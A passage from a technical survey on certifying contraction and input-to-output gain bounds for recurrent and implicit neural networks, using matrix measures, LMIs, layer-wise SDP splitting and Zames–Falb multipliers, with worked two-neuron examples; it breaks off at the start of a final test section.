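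$$\mu_1(A) = \max_j \Big(a_{jj} + \sum_{i \ne j} |a_{ij}|\Big), \qquad \mu_2(A) = \lambda_{\max}\Big(\frac{A + A^\top}{2}\Big), \qquad \mu_\infty(A) = \max_i \Big(a_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i} |a_{ij}|\Big).$$

The last formula follows from the $\ell_\infty$ norm of a matrix, which is its largest row sum of absolute values. Row $i$ of $I + aA$ has the sum $|1 + a\,a_{ii}| + a\sum_{j \ne i}|a_{ij}|$. When $a$ is small, $1 + a\,a_{ii}$ is positive, so we can drop its absolute value, and $a_{ii}$ keeps its sign.

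A negative measure implies contraction. If two copies of $\dot h = -h + \phi(Wh + u)$ receive the same input, the difference $d$ between their states satisfies $\dot d = Jd$ with $J = -I + DW$. Here $D$ is a diagonal matrix that may change over time, and its entries lie between 0 and 1 because each activation has slopes in $[0,1]$. Suppose $\mu(-I + DW) \le -c$ for every such $D$, with $c > 0$. Over a short time $a$, the norm of $d$ is multiplied by at most $\|I + aJ\|$, up to terms much smaller than $a$. Subtracting the old norm, dividing by $a$ and letting $a$ go to zero shows that $|d|$ changes at a rate of at most $\mu(J)|d| \le -c|d|$, so $|d(t)| \le e^{-ct}|d(0)|$.

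The same argument works in any norm and for any smooth system if $J$ is the average Jacobian on the segment between the two states. The matrix measure is convex, so its value at the average Jacobian is at most its largest value on the segment. Davydov, Proskurnikov and Bullo (2021), in *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks*, extend this to activations with kinks, such as ReLU, by proving that bounding the measure of the Jacobian at almost every point is enough.

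The measure of a matrix is at least the largest real part of its eigenvalues and at most its norm. Kozachkov and Slotine (2022), in *Matrix Measure Flows*, point out that the eigenvalues of a nonlinear network's Jacobian usually give only local results, while norms give global results that are often too conservative. Measures lie between the two and still give global results.

### Why two slope patterns are enough

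In the previous section, the exact Euclidean test for a given $P$ needed all $2^n$ patterns of slopes. In the weighted $\ell_\infty$ norm $\max_i |d_i|/\eta_i$, two patterns are enough. The measure of $-I + DW$ is the largest of the $n$ numbers

$$-1 + D_i\Big(w_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i} |w_{ij}|\,\frac{\eta_j}{\eta_i}\Big),$$

and the slope $D_i$ appears only in the $i$-th of them. We can therefore pick the worst slope for each row separately. Each number is linear in its slope, so the worst slope is 0 or 1, and it is enough to compare all slopes at 0 with all slopes at 1. The network contracts at rate $1 - \max(0, \mu(W))$, where $\mu$ is the measure for the weighted norm, whenever this rate is positive. Davydov and colleagues prove a two-matrix formula for any slope range, including ranges with negative slopes.

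In a Hopfield network, $\dot h = -h + W\phi(h) + u$, the slopes multiply the columns of $W$, so the same reasoning applies to the $\ell_1$ norm, whose measure uses column sums. The opposite pairings, Hopfield with $\ell_\infty$ and firing-rate with $\ell_1$, also have closed forms, but weaker ones. Row $i$ of the Hopfield Jacobian contains the slopes of all the neurons, so the worst case can set neuron $i$'s own slope to 0 and the others to 1, and a negative self-weight no longer helps.

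The simplification depends on these architectures. In the general Lurie form, one activation can influence several rows, so for given weights $\eta$, Davydov and colleagues bound the worst case with a mixed-integer linear program, a much harder kind of problem. They do not settle how to choose the best $\eta$.

### Finding the weights

Let $M$ be the matrix $W$ with its diagonal unchanged and absolute values taken everywhere else. The measure of $W$ is at most $b$ exactly when

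$$M\eta \le b\,\eta$$

holds in every entry. For a fixed $b$, these inequalities are linear in $\eta$, so a linear program can decide whether suitable weights exist. Repeating it with different values of $b$ finds the smallest one.

The linear program is unnecessary for slopes in $[0,1]$ and equal leak rates. The off-diagonal entries of $M$ are then nonnegative, so by Perron–Frobenius theory its eigenvalue with the largest real part is real, and this eigenvalue is the best possible $b$. If every neuron can influence every other, directly or through other neurons, the corresponding eigenvector is positive and gives the weights. The linear program is needed when the two ends of the slope range give different inequalities, for instance when activations may decrease.

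### The two-neuron network in continuous and discrete time

For the two-neuron network,

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & -0.5 \end{bmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $\pm\sqrt{0.89} \approx \pm 0.943$. The continuous-time network therefore contracts at a rate of about 0.057, with weights $\eta = (1, 0.554)$. The weights are essential, because with equal weights the first row gives 1.3 and the test fails.

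Neuron 2's negative self-weight is also essential, because replacing it with zero raises the largest eigenvalue to 1.088. An earlier test by Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine replaces negative self-weights with zero, so the network fails it.

In discrete time, the relevant quantity is the norm of $DW$, which takes absolute values on the diagonal too. The smallest bound that any choice of neuron weights can give is 1.3, the spectral radius of the matrix with rows (0.5, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.5). Because this exceeds 1, no such norm certifies contraction, although the LMI proves that the network contracts by a factor of 0.8 per step.

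The results differ because neuron 2 has a negative self-weight. As with the single neuron of weight −3, such feedback helps in continuous time but not in discrete time, where it carries up to half of neuron 2's difference into the next step with its sign reversed. The norm counts only the size of that contribution.

We can follow the change from one case to the other with the damped update $h \leftarrow (1-a)h + a\,\phi(Wh + u)$. At full slope, the update multiplies neuron 2's difference by $1 - 1.5a$ and then adds neuron 1's contribution. This multiplier is nonnegative when $a \le 2/3$, and for those step sizes the update contracts in the continuous-time norm by a factor of $1 - 0.057a$, which is 0.962 at $a = 2/3$. Above about $a = 0.72$, no choice of neuron weights gives a norm in which the update contracts.

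Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞*, turn this observation into a general theorem. A Lipschitz system $\dot x = f(x)$ never increases distances in the $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm exactly when

$$f(x) = -\gamma x + g(x)$$

for some $\gamma \ge 0$ and some $g$ with Lipschitz constant at most $\gamma$ in that norm. To prove that every such system has this form, they add enough $\gamma x$ to make the diagonal of the Jacobian nonnegative. The measure and the norm then coincide.

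The discrete-time failure comes from weighting each neuron separately. The two-neuron network contracts by a factor of 0.9 per step in the norm $\max(|2d_1 + d_2|, |d_1 + 2d_2|)$, which is an $\ell_\infty$ norm after a change of coordinates. The norm's unit ball is a parallelogram with corners $\pm(1,-1)$ and $\pm(\tfrac13, \tfrac13)$, so checking the four slope patterns at two corners is enough to verify this. But in a norm that mixes neurons, a slope can affect several rows, and the search for the norm is no longer a linear program.

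### Cost and tightness compared with the LMI

For 1,000 neurons, the linear program has 1,000 unknown weights, while the LMI has 501,500 unknowns in $P$ and $Q$. According to Kuang and Lin, bounding a Lipschitz constant for matrices of size $d$ takes on the order of $d^2$ operations in the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, about as many as evaluating the network. In the Euclidean norm, it takes on the order of $d^3$ operations with eigenvalue methods and roughly $d^{3.5}$ with semidefinite programming.

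The two-neuron network is an example of how loose the $\ell_\infty$ rate can be. The continuous-time LMI from *Contracting Neural Networks* certifies a rate of 0.35, six times the $\ell_\infty$ rate, with $Q = I$ and a $P$ that has 0.8 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it. No method could certify more than 0.5, because a difference in neuron 1 decays at that rate when neuron 1 has slope 1 and neuron 2 has slope 0.

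Most of this loss comes from discarding the signs of the connections between neurons. If neuron 1 excites neuron 2 and neuron 2 inhibits neuron 1, the two effects partly cancel, but both enter $M$ as excitation. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1.5) and (−1.5, 0) fails the $\ell_\infty$ test because $M$ has the eigenvalue 1.5, but the network contracts at rate 0.25 in the Euclidean norm.

Weighted $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms cannot certify this example even when the weight matrix mixes neurons. Kuang and Lin prove that a diagonalisable two-dimensional linear system is non-expansive in such a norm, with any invertible weight matrix, only if its eigenvalues have non-positive real parts and imaginary parts no larger in magnitude than the real parts. With all slopes at 1, the example has eigenvalues $-1 \pm 1.5i$, which violate this condition. These norms therefore cannot certify systems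 that rotate much faster than they decay. The corresponding condition in higher dimensions is unknown.

Ignoring signs has the advantage that the certificate still holds after neurons, or connections between them, are deleted. Deleting a connection between two neurons can only lower entries of $M$, so its largest eigenvalue cannot rise. Deleting whole neurons is safe for the same reason. Conditions that rely on cancellation lack this property. Davydov and colleagues give a three-neuron Hopfield network that has a single globally stable equilibrium under constant input because two connections of strength 15 and −15 balance each other. Without the −15 connection, the network with $\phi(x) = x$ diverges at a rate of about 1.2.

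The approach also extends to activations with unbounded slope, such as the squared ReLU. If all eigenvalues of $M$ have negative real parts and every neuron has a positive leak, the network contracts for every nondecreasing activation.

Matrix measures can also be used when the weights change while the network runs. If learning follows $\dot W = -\gamma W + G$, Kozachkov and Slotine show that $\mu(W)$ changes at a rate of at most $-\gamma\mu(W) + \mu(G)$. In their simulation, a network of 100 tanh neurons starts out chaotic. A learning rule that weakens connections between neurons active at the same time brings the Euclidean measure of the weights below 1, and the activity then converges to a single state. The argument relies on the weights changing much more slowly than the neurons.

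### Implicit networks and errors in each coordinate

An implicit network replaces a stack of layers with an equation, $x = \phi(Ax + Bu)$, and uses the solution $x$ as its hidden vector. This solution is an equilibrium of the continuous-time firing-rate network under constant input. *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions* (Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues, 2021) proves that the equation has exactly one solution for every input if $\mu(A) < 1$ in some weighted $\ell_\infty$ norm. The damped update from the two-neuron example computes this solution. El Ghaoui and colleagues had earlier required the spectral radius of the entrywise absolute value of $A$ to be below 1, which is the discrete-time test. The two-neuron matrix satisfies $\mu(A) < 1$ but not this earlier condition.

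Jafarpour and colleagues also show that when the input changes, the solution moves by at most $\|B\|/(1 - \max(0, \mu(A)))$ times the size of the input change. This bound can be very loose when $\mu(A)$ is near 1. For the two-neuron network with $B = I$ and the weights above, it allows neuron 1 to move by 32 times the largest input change, whereas the true worst case is 2 times.

The $\ell_\infty$ norm suits problems where each input coordinate has its own error limit, as with sensors of known accuracy or small changes to every pixel of an image. The possible inputs then form a box, as in interval propagation. A Euclidean bound has to cover the corners of this box, which for a $32 \times 32$ colour image (3,072 input values) are about 55 times as far from the centre as the faces. Converting a Euclidean gain bound to per-pixel errors can therefore multiply it by about 55.

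Jafarpour and colleagues tested their method on image classification. With 100 hidden neurons, its best average accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST was 97.7%, against 97.2% for El Ghaoui's condition and 97.6% for a Euclidean method called MON. Penalising the gain bound during training reduced the bound by a factor of about 100. They also compared convolutional versions with 81 channels on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Their networks had better certified robustness to per-pixel changes than MON, but they obtained MON's certificate by converting a Euclidean bound, so part of the advantage comes from the conversion. Their networks also kept more accuracy under an actual attack, a comparison that does not depend on the conversion.

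Monotone operator theory provides more algorithms for finding the equilibrium. Its usual Euclidean form concerns equations $F(x) = 0$ in which $(F(x) - F(y))^\top(x - y)$ is never negative. In *Non-Euclidean Monotone Operator Theory with Applications to Recurrent Neural Networks*, Davydov, Jafarpour and colleagues (2022) replace this inner-product condition with one on the matrix measure, so that $F$ is strongly monotone exactly when $\dot x = -F(x)$ is contracting. They show that the standard algorithms still work and that some have better guarantees. The simplest repeats $x \leftarrow x - aF(x)$. With a condition number of 10 in the relevant norm, each step is guaranteed to multiply the distance to the equilibrium by at most about 0.995 in the Euclidean norm and 0.9 in a weighted $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm.

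They tested three algorithms on a random network of 200 neurons and 50 inputs, adjusted so that $\mu_\infty(A) \le 0.99$. The unweighted Euclidean measure of $A$ was 1.0034, just too large for the corresponding guarantee. Two of the algorithms converged at the same speed, with a predicted factor of 0.991 per step. The third, Peaceman–Rachford splitting, converged slowly with a step size of 0.111, the largest the theory allows, and much faster with a step size of 0.9015, which the theory does not cover.

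## Bounding how much a trained network amplifies input changes

A contraction certificate proves that a network forgets its starting state. Someone who feeds the network noisy measurements also needs to know how far the noise can move the output. The contraction factor already gives a rough answer. In the norm with $P$ equal to 1 on the diagonal and 0.4 off it, the two-neuron network contracts by a factor of 0.851 per step, and an input change of size $e$ adds at most $\sqrt{1.4}\,e$ to the distance between two copies. Adding up these contributions over time and returning to the ordinary norm bounds the incremental gain by

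$$\sqrt{1.4/0.6}\,/\,(1 - 0.851) \approx 10.3 .$$

The norm with the better contraction factor, 0.8, weights directions more unevenly and gives a gain bound of 10.4. An LMI that bounds the gain directly gives a much tighter bound than either norm.

### Adding energy to the Lyapunov inequality

Run two copies of $h_{t+1} = \phi(Wh_t + u_t)$ with output $y_t = h_t$, and let $V_t = \Delta h_t^\top P \Delta h_t$ be the squared distance between them. Instead of asking only that $V$ decrease, ask that at every step

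$$V_{t+1} - V_t + |\Delta y_t|^2 - \gamma^2 |\Delta u_t|^2 \le 0 .$$

The distance may now grow, but the size of the input change limits how much. Summing this inequality over time, as in the proof for one neuron, shows that the incremental gain is at most $\gamma$.

The activation enters through the same slope constraint as before, except that its input difference is now $W\Delta h + \Delta u$. Adding $2\Delta w^\top Q(W\Delta h + \Delta u - \Delta w) \ge 0$ to the left side and demanding the inequality for all vectors $\Delta h$, $\Delta w$ and $\Delta u$ gives

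$$\begin{bmatrix} I - P & W^\top Q & 0 \\ QW & P - 2Q & Q \\ 0 & Q & -\gamma^2 I \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

For an output $y = Ch$, the identity in the first block is replaced by $C^\top C$. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020) prove a version for the general Lurie form in *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks*. They also show that if the contraction LMI holds strictly, the gain LMI has a solution for some finite $\gamma$.

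After training, $W$ is fixed and the unknowns $P$, $Q$ and $\gamma^2$ all appear linearly, so minimising $\gamma^2$ is an SDP. During training, $W$ is also unknown and the product $QW$ makes the problem non-convex, so networks with a prescribed gain need a different parameterisation.

### The two-neuron network again

For this network the smallest value the LMI can certify is exactly $\gamma = 5$. The certificate is $Q = 5I$ and a $P$ with eigenvalue 7.5 on $(1,1)$ and 2.5 on $(1,-1)$. Because $W$ swaps these two directions, the six-by-six matrix splits into

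$$\begin{bmatrix} -6.5 & 6.5 & 0 \\ 6.5 & -7.5 & 5 \\ 0 & 5 & -25 \end{bmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{bmatrix} -1.5 & -1.5 & 0 \\ -1.5 & -2.5 & 5 \\ 0 & 5 & -25 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Eliminating the last row and column of each block adds $5^2/25 = 1$ to its middle entry. The remaining $2 \times 2$ matrix has determinant zero and equal diagonal entries, $-6.5$ for one block and $-1.5$ for the other, so neither block has a positive eigenvalue.

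No other certificate gives a smaller bound. Exchanging the two neurons turns $W$ into $-W$, so averaging any certificate with the version that has the neurons exchanged gives another valid certificate, with $Q = qI$. The LMI then reduces to $\gamma^2 \ge q^2/(0.4q - 1)$. The right-hand side has its minimum of 25 at $q = 5$, so $\gamma \ge 5$.

The certified gain of 5 is an upper bound, and the true gain may be lower. Computing the true gain exactly is hard in general, since even the Lipschitz constant of a feedforward network is NP-hard to compute, but any pair of inputs gives a lower bound. If every slope is 1, the network is linear, and the input change it amplifies most repeats every four steps and has a gain of about 3.14. The true gain therefore lies between about 3.14 and 5. *Conservatism* is the gap between what a method certifies and what is true of the network. Here, the certified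 gain is at most 59% too high.

Such a bracket only limits how conservative the upper bound can be, because the lower bound may be loose, as it is here. With the switching inputs that showed the contraction factor of 0.8 to be exact, we can add an input change of size $e$ to the active neuron at each step, choosing the sign that reinforces the existing difference. The difference then grows toward $e/(1 - 0.8) = 5e$, and over a long run the energy ratio approaches 25.

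The LMI is therefore exact for ReLU. It is also exact for tanh, because a large input pushes one neuron's slope as close to 0 as desired while the other neuron stays near its steepest point. Linearising at a single state missed the worst case, which needs slopes that change over time.

### Energy gain and peak gain

A small disturbance that lasts for many steps can have a large energy. An input change of size 0.01 at each of 10,000 steps has energy norm $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.01^2} = 1$. A gain of 5 then bounds the change in the final state only by 5, which is 500 times the size of any single input change. The same gain keeps the root-mean-square output change to at most 0.05, but the inequality alone would allow all the energy of the output change to be concentrated in one burst.

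Contraction rules out the burst, because the step-by-step argument that gave 10.3 also applies to maxima. No state changes by more than about 0.103, however many steps the network runs. For tolerances that must hold at every moment, the relevant quantity is the *peak-to-peak gain*, the largest ratio of the maximum output change to the maximum input change when both copies start in the same state. For the two-neuron network, this gain is at least 5, which the switching inputs reach, and at most 10.3.

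Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, use a bound of this kind for observers, networks that estimate a plant's state from its measurements. Suppose the observer contracts by a factor $\alpha$ in the norm weighted by $P$, and its one-step prediction is wrong by at most $e$. Its estimate eventually stays within

$$\frac{2e}{1 - \alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_{\max}(P)}{\lambda_{\min}(P)}}$$

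of the true state. Prediction errors that persist forever have infinite energy, so an energy gain would give no bound at all over an unlimited run.

Another measure compares the change in the last output alone with the energy of all input changes up to that step. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, use this measure, arguing that a gain over whole sequences can understate sensitivity. In their example, input changes of 4 and 3 produce output changes of 5 and 0. The ratio over the whole sequence is $5/5 = 1$, although the ratio for the first step alone is $5/4$.

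The argument holds for that pair of inputs but not for the gain, which is the largest ratio over all pairs. Leaving the second input unchanged gives a ratio of at least $5/4$. For any causal network, the sequence gain is at least as large as the final-output gain. The final-output gain is preferable because it can bound one particular output much more tightly.

### Certified bounds against attacks on trained networks

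Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested their method, RNN-SDP, on 100 tanh networks trained to predict water levels in a simulated three-tank system. The method unrolls the network for $N$ steps and applies the slope constraints to all $N$ steps at once. It treats the initial hidden state as part of the input, which matters in predictive control because the controller repeatedly restarts the model.

For comparison, they searched for the most damaging inputs by gradient ascent from five random starting points. For one-step sequences, the certified bound was less than 1% above the largest ratio found. The gap widened with length and settled at roughly 30% for sequences of up to 100 steps. Random sampling with ten million pairs found much smaller ratios than gradient ascent, especially for long sequences, so relying on it would have made the networks look safer than they were.

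Hamelbeck and Schiffer attribute the 30% mainly to approximation errors that build up over the steps. That is plausible, but gradient ascent finds only local maxima, so the lower bound may be too low, as it was for the two-neuron network. The test networks were also fairly easy cases, because training pushed the spectral norm of the recurrent weights below 1, which made every network contract in the ordinary norm. The 30% may not carry over to networks that need a carefully weighted norm.

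The paper gives neither the hidden size nor solving times, but unrolling takes a lot of computation. With 20 hidden neurons and three inputs, the matrix for 100 steps would have 2,320 rows, while the gain LMI has 43 rows and covers sequences of every length. Unrolling also requires a separate SDP for each length up to $N$ to bound all the outputs in the sequence.

Revay and colleagues (2021) fitted larger recurrent equilibrium networks, with 75 states and 150 activations, to vibration measurements from an F-16 fighter jet. They fixed a bound on each network's gain before training. For bounds of 10, 20, 40, 60 and 100, gradient ascent found gains of 8.8, 17.5, 36.7, 44.9 and 60.6 in the trained networks. The bounds of 10, 20 and 40 are therefore within about 15% of the true gains. The wider gap at 100 may come from a loose LMI bound, or the network's true gain may be well below 100. Solving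 the gain LMI again with the final weights fixed could lower the upper bound and would help to separate the two explanations.

The same experiments provide only attack results for an ordinary recurrent network with 340 neurons and an LSTM with 170. The ordinary network was typically about ten times as sensitive as the equilibrium networks, but the attacks do not show how sensitive it could be in the worst case.

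### Splitting the problem by layers

The gain LMI for a recurrent network with 340 neurons has 57,970 unknowns in $P$ alone. Much of the work on reducing computation instead addresses problems that are large because each step contains many layers. A linear plant controlled by a deep feedforward network is a recurrent system of this type. Its state may have only a few entries, but the SDP has a multiplier for every neuron in every layer.

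Each layer interacts only with its neighbours, so the part of the matrix that describes the network has nonzero blocks only on the diagonal and next to it. LipSDP, the standard SDP for bounding the Lipschitz constant of a feedforward network, has the same structure. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP as severely limited for deep and wide networks. Chordal decomposition uses the sparsity to replace the large matrix constraint with many small ones, but their number still grows with depth.

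A cheaper approach goes through the layers one at a time by block elimination. Starting from $\Xi_1 = -I$, layer $l$ with weights $W_l$ and diagonal multiplier $\Lambda_l$ leaves

$$\Xi_{l+1} = -2\Lambda_l - \Lambda_l W_l \Xi_l^{-1} W_l^\top \Lambda_l ,$$

which must stay negative definite. LipSDP optimises all the multipliers together. A method called ECLipsE chooses each $\Lambda_l$ with a small SDP before moving on, and its fast variant uses the formula $\Lambda_l = I/\|W_l \Xi_l^{-1} W_l^\top\|$. The computer then needs to hold only a few matrices at once. Even the fast variant is never worse than multiplying the layers' spectral norms, because the formula guarantees $\Xi_{l+1} \preceq -I/\|W_l \Xi_l^{-1} W_l^\top\|$.

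A single Lipschitz constant does not record which directions the network amplifies, so the small-gain test, which combines that constant with the plant's equations, is often loose. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* keeps more of this information by splitting the full LMI into a plant part and a network part, joined by three matrices. The small-gain test corresponds to fixing two of these matrices as multiples of the identity and the third as zero. The new method adjusts all three in turns, and each pass through the layers leaves an SDP whose size depends only on the plant and the last two layers.

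The paper compares the methods on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. These are its gain bounds for a five-dimensional plant and networks with 50 neurons per layer:

| Method | 20 layers | 60 layers | 100 layers | 5,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SDP | 7.76 | 7.68 | out of memory | out of memory |
| Split, multipliers from first-order optimisation | 7.91 | 7.75 | 7.98 | out of memory |
| Split, multipliers from a formula | 8.85 | 8.54 | 8.75 | 7.72 |
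| Small gain, multipliers from the same formula | 10.74 | 10.73 | 11.40 | 10.29 |

The full SDP and its chordal version both ran out of memory at 80 layers, or 4,000 neurons. Solving one small SDP per layer took more than an hour for 5,000 layers. The split method took about as long as the small-gain test on networks of up to 120 layers with 20 neurons each. On a spacecraft docking problem with a trained controller that had two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the full SDP certified a gain of 1.15, the best split method 1.23 and the best small-gain test 1.79.

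None of this helps much with an ordinary recurrent network that has thousands of hidden neurons. Such a network has one wide layer per step, so it can be split only across time, and unrolling it to do that gives up the guarantee for sequences of all lengths. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives less conservative multipliers for comparing the network only with its zero solution. These can tighten the bound, but they don't make large networks easier to handle.

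### Bounds for a limited region

The gain of 5 for the two-neuron network depends on inputs strong enough to switch neurons off. If the activation is tanh and its inputs always stay between −1 and 1, its slopes lie between 0.42 and 1, and the LMI for this slope range certifies a gain of about 3.7.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer tried the same idea on their tank models. They limited the inputs to $[-1, 1]$, propagated intervals through the unrolled network, and gave each neuron its own slope range at each step. The bounds fell by only 1.1% on average. Tanh is steepest near zero, which the restricted inputs still reach, so the network could still operate where it is most sensitive. They conclude that the improvement is too small to justify giving up a bound that is valid for all inputs.

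A region can help more when it is a small neighbourhood of one input. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) bound how far the output of a feedforward ReLU network can move when the input moves by at most $\varepsilon$ from a given point. They add the input constraint to the SDP with its own multiplier and describe ReLU more precisely than slope bounds do. If $p = \mathrm{ReLU}(q)$, then $p$ and $p - q$ are both nonnegative and their product is zero. Products of these nonnegative quantities, even from different neurons, are also nonnegative, which gives further valid constraints.

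They also solve the dual SDP. If its solution satisfies a rank condition, the bound is exact and the solution gives the worst input. The SDPs are too large to solve for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first construct a smaller network that behaves identically near the chosen input. This works because a ReLU that stays on throughout the neighbourhood is linear there, and one that stays off outputs zero.

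In a recurrent network, a regional bound also requires a proof that both trajectories stay in the region, which is the harder part for the two-neuron network. If both activation inputs lie between −1 and 1, the states can be as large as 0.76, and the weights can turn them into an activation input of 0.99. External inputs must then be smaller than 0.01 to guarantee that the trajectories stay in this square region, so with this region the gain of 3.7 applies only when the network receives almost no input.

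## Using time and repetition: Zames–Falb multipliers

The slope constraints behind the gain bound of 5 apply to each neuron at each time step separately, so they would still hold if the activation function differed between neurons and changed from step to step. Most recurrent networks use the same function in every neuron at every step. Zames–Falb multipliers take this into account and can make a gain bound several times smaller. But they compare the network only with its zero solution, so the bound limits how far an input can drive the output from zero and does not limit how far apart two different inputs can drive the outputs.

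### Inequalities between neurons and between times

Take any two activation inputs $v_k$ and $v_l$, from different neurons, different times or both, with outputs $w_k = \phi(v_k)$ and $w_l = \phi(v_l)$. A nondecreasing function never gives the larger input the smaller output, so

$$(v_k - v_l)(w_k - w_l) \ge 0 .$$

If the slope is also at most 1, then $x = v - w$, the activation's input minus its output, is a nondecreasing function of $v$ too. The same reasoning gives $(w_k - w_l)(x_k - x_l) \ge 0$.

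With more than two inputs, the lists of $w$ and $x$ values have the same order, from smallest to largest. The sum of products $\sum_k w_k x_k$ is then at least as large as the sum after any reshuffling of the $x$ values. In matrix form, $w^\top (I - \Pi)\,x \ge 0$ for every permutation matrix $\Pi$. We may also add the pair $(0, 0)$ to the lists, because $\phi(0) = 0$. Adding up such inequalities with nonnegative weights gives

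$$w^\top Q\,(v - w) \ge 0$$

for every *doubly hyperdominant* matrix $Q$, which means that the off-diagonal entries of $Q$ are at most zero and all its row and column sums are at least zero. The matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) gives back the inequality for two neurons, and nonnegative diagonal matrices give the constraints of the earlier sections. Willems and Brockett applied such rearrangement inequalities to stability in 1968.

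Turner (2021), in *Zames-Falb Multipliers*, derives the inequality between different times in another way. The integral $F$ of a nondecreasing $\phi$ is convex, and a convex function lies above its tangents, so

$$\big(v(t) - v(t-\tau)\big)\,\phi(v(t)) \;\ge\; F(v(t)) - F(v(t-\tau)).$$

When we integrate over all time, the right side vanishes because $v(t)$ and $v(t-\tau)$ run through the same values. The activation output therefore correlates at least as well with its own input as with any delayed copy of that input. If $\phi$ is odd, like tanh, $F$ is even and the same bound holds for the delayed copy with its sign reversed. The multiplier may then have positive off-diagonal entries, provided that the absolute values of all off-diagonal entries in each row and column sum to at most the diagonal entry. *Detecting Destabilizing Nonlinearities in Absolute Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time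 Feedback Systems* (2025) calls such matrices doubly dominant. ReLU is not odd, so it does not allow this extension.

### A filter with a memory of N steps

An LMI for a single step contains only current quantities, so a constraint between different times needs a filter that stores past values. The filter that Vahedi Noori and colleagues use keeps the last $N$ values of $v$ and $w$, where $N$ is its horizon. The multiplier consists of one matrix $Q_j$ for each lag $j$ from $-N$ to $N$. With $x_t = v_t - w_t$ and all signals zero before $t = 0$, define

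$$s_t = w_t^\top Q_0 x_t + \sum_{j=1}^{N} \big( w_t^\top Q_j x_{t-j} + w_{t-j}^\top Q_{-j}\, x_t \big).$$

The entries of every $Q_j$ must be at most zero, except on the diagonal of $Q_0$, and the sum of all the $Q_j$ must have nonnegative row and column sums. Stacking all time steps from 0 to $T$ then gives one large doubly hyperdominant matrix, and therefore

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} s_t \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } T .$$

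This IQC is dynamic because it acts on filtered signals. It is also *hard*, meaning that the sum is nonnegative at every finite $T$. A *soft* IQC guarantees nonnegativity only for the infinite sum, and only for signals with finite energy.

For one neuron, the inequality $\sum_t w_t (x_t - x_{t+1}) \ge 0$ is soft because its partial sums can be negative. For example, if $\phi(v) = v/2$ and the first two inputs are 2 and 4, then $w_0 = 1$, $x_0 = 1$ and $x_1 = 2$, so the first term is −1. The hard version, $\sum_t (w_t - w_{t-1})\,x_t \ge 0$, contains the same products but includes each one only once both factors have occurred. Finite energy is part of what a stability proof has to establish, so a soft IQC needs an additional argument, whereas a hard one can be used directly in a sum over finitely many steps.

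To build the LMI, we add the filter's memory to the state. The augmented state $\hat h_t$ contains $h_t$ and the last $N$ values of $v$ and $w$ before time $t$. With $V(\hat h) = \hat h^\top P \hat h$, we require that

$$V(\hat h_{t+1}) - V(\hat h_t) + |y_t|^2 - \gamma^2 |u_t|^2 + 2 s_t < 0$$

for all nonzero vectors $(\hat h_t, w_t, u_t)$. The unknowns $P$, $Q_j$ and $\gamma^2$ enter linearly, so minimising $\gamma^2$ is again an SDP. Because the sum of the $s_t$ is nonnegative, summing over time as before shows that, from a zero initial state, the output energy is at most $\gamma^2$ times the input energy. Without input, the state converges to zero from every starting point. A longer horizon never makes the optimal bound worse, because padding a certificate for $N$ with zeros gives one for $N + 1$.

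### What ReLU adds

For $w = \mathrm{ReLU}(v)$, the properties already used for local Lipschitz bounds ($w \ge 0$, $w - v \ge 0$ and a zero product in each neuron) give the constraint

$$(w - v)^\top Q_a (w - v) + w^\top Q_b\, w + 2\,w^\top Q_c\,(w - v) \ge 0,$$

where $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ are symmetric matrices with nonnegative entries and $Q_c$ has nonnegative entries off the diagonal. The diagonal of $Q_c$ can be anything, because it multiplies products that are zero. Choosing $Q_a = Q_b = 0$ and $Q_c = -Q$ recovers the doubly hyperdominant constraint, but the conditions on row and column sums are no longer necessary.

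The new dynamic IQC of Vahedi Noori and colleagues extends this constraint to products of quantities from different times, with separate matrices for each lag. The product of two nonnegative numbers is nonnegative even when they come from different times, so the extended constraint holds at each step and not only in the sum over steps.

The two-neuron network shows how much positivity can matter. With ReLU and a zero initial state, both hidden values stay nonnegative. Neuron 2 receives $-0.8h_1 - 0.5h_2 + u_2$, which is at most $u_2$, so the energy norms satisfy $\|h_2\| \le \|u_2\|$. For neuron 1, $\|h_1\| \le 0.5\|h_1\| + 0.8\|h_2\| + \|u_1\|$, so $\|h_1\| \le 2\|u_1\| + 1.6\|u_2\|$. Together these bounds give a gain of at most 2.65 relative to the zero solution, while the network's incremental gain is 5.

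Ebihara, Waki and colleagues (2022) use positivity in a more general form in *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers*. A symmetric matrix $C$ is *copositive* if $z^\top C z \ge 0$ for every vector $z$ with nonnegative entries. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) is copositive, although it has a negative eigenvalue. Deciding whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete, so they search among sums of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with nonnegative entries. These sums include every copositive matrix up to size four. Each neuron contributes two entries, $w$ and $w - v$, so size four corresponds to two neurons. With more neurons, the search may miss valid multipliers. Copositive and Zames–Falb multipliers can go into the same LMI, and adding a family never worsens the optimal result.

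### A test with two neurons

Vahedi Noori and colleagues test their method on a small system with two activations and four linear memories:

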